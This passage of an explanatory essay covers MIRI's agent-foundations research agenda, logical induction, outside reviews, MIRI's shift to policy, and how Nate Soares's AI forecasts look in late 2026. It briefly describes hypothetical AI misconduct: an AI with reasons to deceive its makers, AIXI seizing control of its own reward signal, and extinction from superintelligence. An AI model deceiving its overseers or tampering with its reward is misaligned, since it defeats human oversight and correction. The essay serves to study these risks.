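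In the technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few others were studying and that people could make progress on immediately. A solution also had to help with building aligned systems in particular, not just capable ones. They left out problems that people could safely hand over to a future AI. Removing an AI's reasons to deceive its makers is not one of these, because it would be unsafe to rely on an AI that still has those reasons to work out how to remove them.

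Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for intelligence in general, like the one Shannon gave computer chess in 1950. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Shannon described a perfect player that searches a tree of every possible move and reply, working backwards from the end of the game. No computer can build the whole tree, but it is hard to explain why a shortcut works without knowing what it approximates.

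### What unlimited computing power leaves unsolved

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's equation for an optimal general intelligence, was the nearest thing to Shannon's tree. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter, simpler descriptions count for more. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, uses the rest to predict the rewards from each course of action, and chooses the one with the highest expected total.

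AIXI requires infinite computing power, but even with it, AIXI would not reliably make diamonds. It is separate from its environment and exchanges only signals with it, whereas a real machine is part of the world and much smaller than the world it has to model. AIXI also maximises a reward that it observes, so its best plan may be to seize control of the reward signal.

Rewriting the goal in terms of the world causes a different problem. Suppose the AI scores a point every second for each carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons and neutrons but nothing labelled "carbon". Soares wanted the AI to work out that its makers meant atoms with six protons. It might instead search the universe for the "true carbon" that its old model described.

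Another reader asked what advances MIRI hoped for in five years. Soares said the obvious target was "fully naturalized AIXI", a solid theory of how to build an aligned AI by brute force, with the agent inside the world. He called five years wildly optimistic for that, so the lesser aim was progress on any one topic in the agenda.

### "What if it had picked Three?"

In the research guide, Soares used a small example to show that choosing an action is harder than it looks. An agent can choose One, Two or Three, and its model of the world is partly wrong.

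| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Medium | High |

The agent looks up the action that its model pairs with the high outcome, picks Two and gets the medium outcome, though Three would have been best. The natural way to find the best action is to work out what would happen under each of the three. But the agent is a fixed program inside another fixed program, and it returns Two on every run. The question of what would happen if the agent returned Three therefore has no clear meaning until somebody specifies which altered universe the question refers to.

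One way to answer in this case is to delete the agent, write "Three" in its place and read off the result. This method fails when something else in the universe depends on the same program. Soares and Fallenstein described an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent changes only its own move and holds the copy's move fixed, defecting always looks one point better. But the two programs always make the same move, so the agent gets 2 points if it cooperates and only 1 if it defects.

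A sensible "what if" must therefore change the copy's move too. Nobody had a general rule for what counts as a copy. A copy might be the same algorithm written in another programming language, or a program that gives the same answer 98% of the time. The problem also arises without copies, because real agents deal with people and machines that predict what they will do.

### The objections from Peter Hurford and Wei Dai

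Hurford's essay on unproven causes questioned whether anyone can reliably affect the distant future without objective measures of progress. Soares thought this was the wrong comparison for theoretical work. He wrote that people are bad at producing large social changes on purpose but have a good record of laying a field's theoretical foundations, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did for computing.

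He also denied that MIRI lacked feedback. Its researchers could check whether their definitions had the properties they wanted, as Andrey Kolmogorov could when he was formalising probability. Soares thought a proof that an idea fails was about as concrete as feedback gets. For example, Stuart Armstrong of FHI had proposed a formal definition of an agent that would not mind its goals being changed, and Fallenstein had found a way to blackmail such an agent.

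Hurford replied in the thread that he regretted the word "unproven". He had meant causes with tight feedback and an experimental approach, and thought MIRI fitted that description only in some ways. Another commenter suggested that MIRI's work was incremental without being empirical. That seems right, and it is a weakness. A proof can show that a definition fails, but not that the definition matters for the machines people will build. Kolmogorov could see from centuries of gambling and insurance what a theory of probability was for. Soares accepted that people could reasonably ask whether an aligned AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty.

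Dai, who introduced one of the decision theories MIRI studied, asked whether the work might be irrelevant or even harmful. It might be irrelevant if AI research could succeed by trial and error, and harmful if MIRI's published ideas helped someone build a dangerous system. Soares agreed that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably make AI arrive sooner. But he thought the default outcome was almost always disaster, so the theory would mostly hasten disasters that were coming anyway, while making some good outcomes possible. He would rather have AI in ten years with solid foundations than in twenty years, built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

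That trade is good only if the theory is finished first, because an unfinished theory would bring the deadline forward without providing any protection. Soares knew this, and elsewhere in the thread he listed failing to finish in time as one reason the research might not matter. Dai's first worry has largely come true, since today's AI came from training large networks and seeing what worked. There is little sign that MIRI's mathematics sped this up.

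### How logical induction works

The first encouraging result came within sixteen months and concerned logical uncertainty. To explain the problem, Soares described a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball down one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine works but not have had time to work out which chute the ball will come down. Standard probability theory cannot describe this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners already know everything that follows from what they know.

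Garrabrant thought of a solution on his walk to work. Critch called it "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics", a line that MIRI used to advertise a talk. The reasoner runs an imaginary market in mathematical statements:

1. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means that the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 30%.
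2. Every day, a slow but reliable process proves a few more statements.
3. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, buy and sell shares by their own rules and try to profit from bad prices.
4. The reasoner sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 30 cents for a long series of statements, each saying that some far-off digit of pi is a 7. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that sells every share at 30 cents therefore pays out a dollar about one time in ten and gains 20 cents a share on average. The reasoner can stop this only by moving the price towards 10 cents, so it arrives at a sensible probability for each new digit long before anyone calculates that digit.

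To find the right prices, the reasoner merges the traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders change continuously with prices. The button example from Garrabrant's exercises uses the same kind of reasoning.

Logical induction also helps with the problem of how a system can trust a smarter successor. A system that proved "if my future self proves A, then A is true" for every statement A would be inconsistent. According to MIRI, a logical inductor can safely believe the weaker claim that if its future self is confident in A, then A is probably true.

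In the 2016 session, Soares called this serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of five big problems. The five were reasoning well about unproved mathematics, identifying the best available decision, learning about a world from inside it, finding what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. He did not say which ones he meant. Unproved mathematics is certainly one, and the self-trust result suggests that reasoning about smarter reasoners is another. The possible third is probably identifying the best decision, because MIRI had early models of agents that used logical inductors to form sane beliefs about their own actions.

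Soares had passed his five-year test very early, though he had both set the test and judged the result. He said the result made him more confident in MIRI's methods but was only one step and "not a tool for aligning AI systems". The method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Even a practical version would guide an AI's beliefs about mathematics but not its goals.

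### What the outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was much less impressed. For its 2016 review, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, four of which were on logical uncertainty. The reviewers were eight academics and four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Dewey, who had answered a question in the AMA while at FHI and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

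The advisers concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that all five results together were about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. They also doubted that the problems were crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

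The judgement on progress deserves some caution. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no academic reviewed it. Only Dewey and another adviser, Paul Christiano, assessed it, after an in-person presentation. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion. But weak work could draw the same reaction as good work that is hard to explain, so the prediction does little to show which kind this was.

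Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others were discussing it. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy over three years, two and a half times as much per year.

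Its doubts about relevance have held up better than its assessment of progress. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, and the companies that make them shape their behaviour mainly with methods that draw little on agent foundations.

### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI started another line of research in 2017, alongside agent foundations. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI was looking for a new way to build powerful AI that would be easier to understand and align than systems trained by today's methods. Engineers would write software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions. MIRI would keep its results private by default.

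Soares described the purpose of both programmes as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but by twenty he no longer was, because mathematicians had worked out better concepts and passed them on. Similarly, logical induction gave "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. Deconfusion is a reasonable goal for basic research, but both it and the secrecy made progress even harder for outsiders to judge.

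In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the newer project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether this was because the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had carried out the work badly. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work, partly because they thought it was going too slowly to be ready before general AI arrived.

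MIRI was still working on agent foundations, and it named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work that year. In the first, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. The second, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth, which is usually the case for an agent smaller than its world.

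MIRI then put policy and communications ahead of research (MIRI, 2024). Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI's own work had not made much progress relative to what was needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some staff expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon had recently attended a Senate forum where the majority leader asked guests for their probability of doom.

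One MIRI staff member added a dissenting note, arguing that research was still MIRI's greatest strength in the longer run and that its theoretical experience could help regulators set safety standards. A commenter feared that MIRI would fail at politics while discouraging people from technical work.

MIRI has since gone further in the same direction. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave current, safe applications available. MIRI's latest listed posts include a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and the launch of a news channel, but no new mathematics.

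Other people have continued to work on the theory. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published a result relevant to the carbon problem. They considered two reasoners that make the same predictions using different internal concepts, and proved conditions under which one reasoner's concepts must translate into the other's. The result is far from enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, but the question is recognisably one from the 2015 agenda.

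### What Soares thinks now

In 2015, Soares slightly preferred building aligned AI to worldwide coordination, but he has since reversed that preference. According to MIRI, he and Yudkowsky believed by 2024 that humans should not attempt alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, perhaps through brain emulation (copying brains into computers), and leave alignment to those smarter people. In the AMA, Soares had called brain emulation hard to achieve and expected attempts at it to produce AI along the way. Halting AI development would remove part of that difficulty by giving brain research more time.

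In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI whose title is its argument. Soares also co-wrote a shorter statement of the case, *The Problem*, with five others (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that governments could still prevent this.

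Soares left unanswered an AMA question about whether his worries had affected his retirement savings. Gioino (2026) answered it in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

### How his forecasts look in late 2026

Asked by a reader when AI would arrive, Soares first answered "Eventually". He then gave a 90% interval of perhaps 5 to 80 years, assuming no global catastrophe. That runs from 2020 to 2095, so the forecast can now be wrong only if AI arrives after 2095. The range was honest about how little he knew, but too wide to be much help to someone planning a career.

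AI now looks likely to arrive towards the early end of that range, if it has not already. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, though the tasks have since changed. Soares did not define "AI" in his answer, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast comes true.

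Soares also "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is very fast, but it is not yet the takeoff Soares described, in which a system that is better than people at designing AI can change its own software and get new hardware. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and METR found that it usually matches or beats skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, but people still direct the work. It may soon become clear whether his forecast was right. His assumption that hardware was not the bottleneck looks weaker now, because today's best models need enormous data centres.

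His third forecast was that a single AI system would probably become dominant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all have models near the frontier, and the best openly released Chinese models are some months behind. Soares had said that several powers were more likely to coexist if early designs were open and the leaders advanced at a similar pace, and both conditions partly hold. But he was predicting the long run and expected the period before it to "look pretty strange", so today's competition does not prove him wrong.
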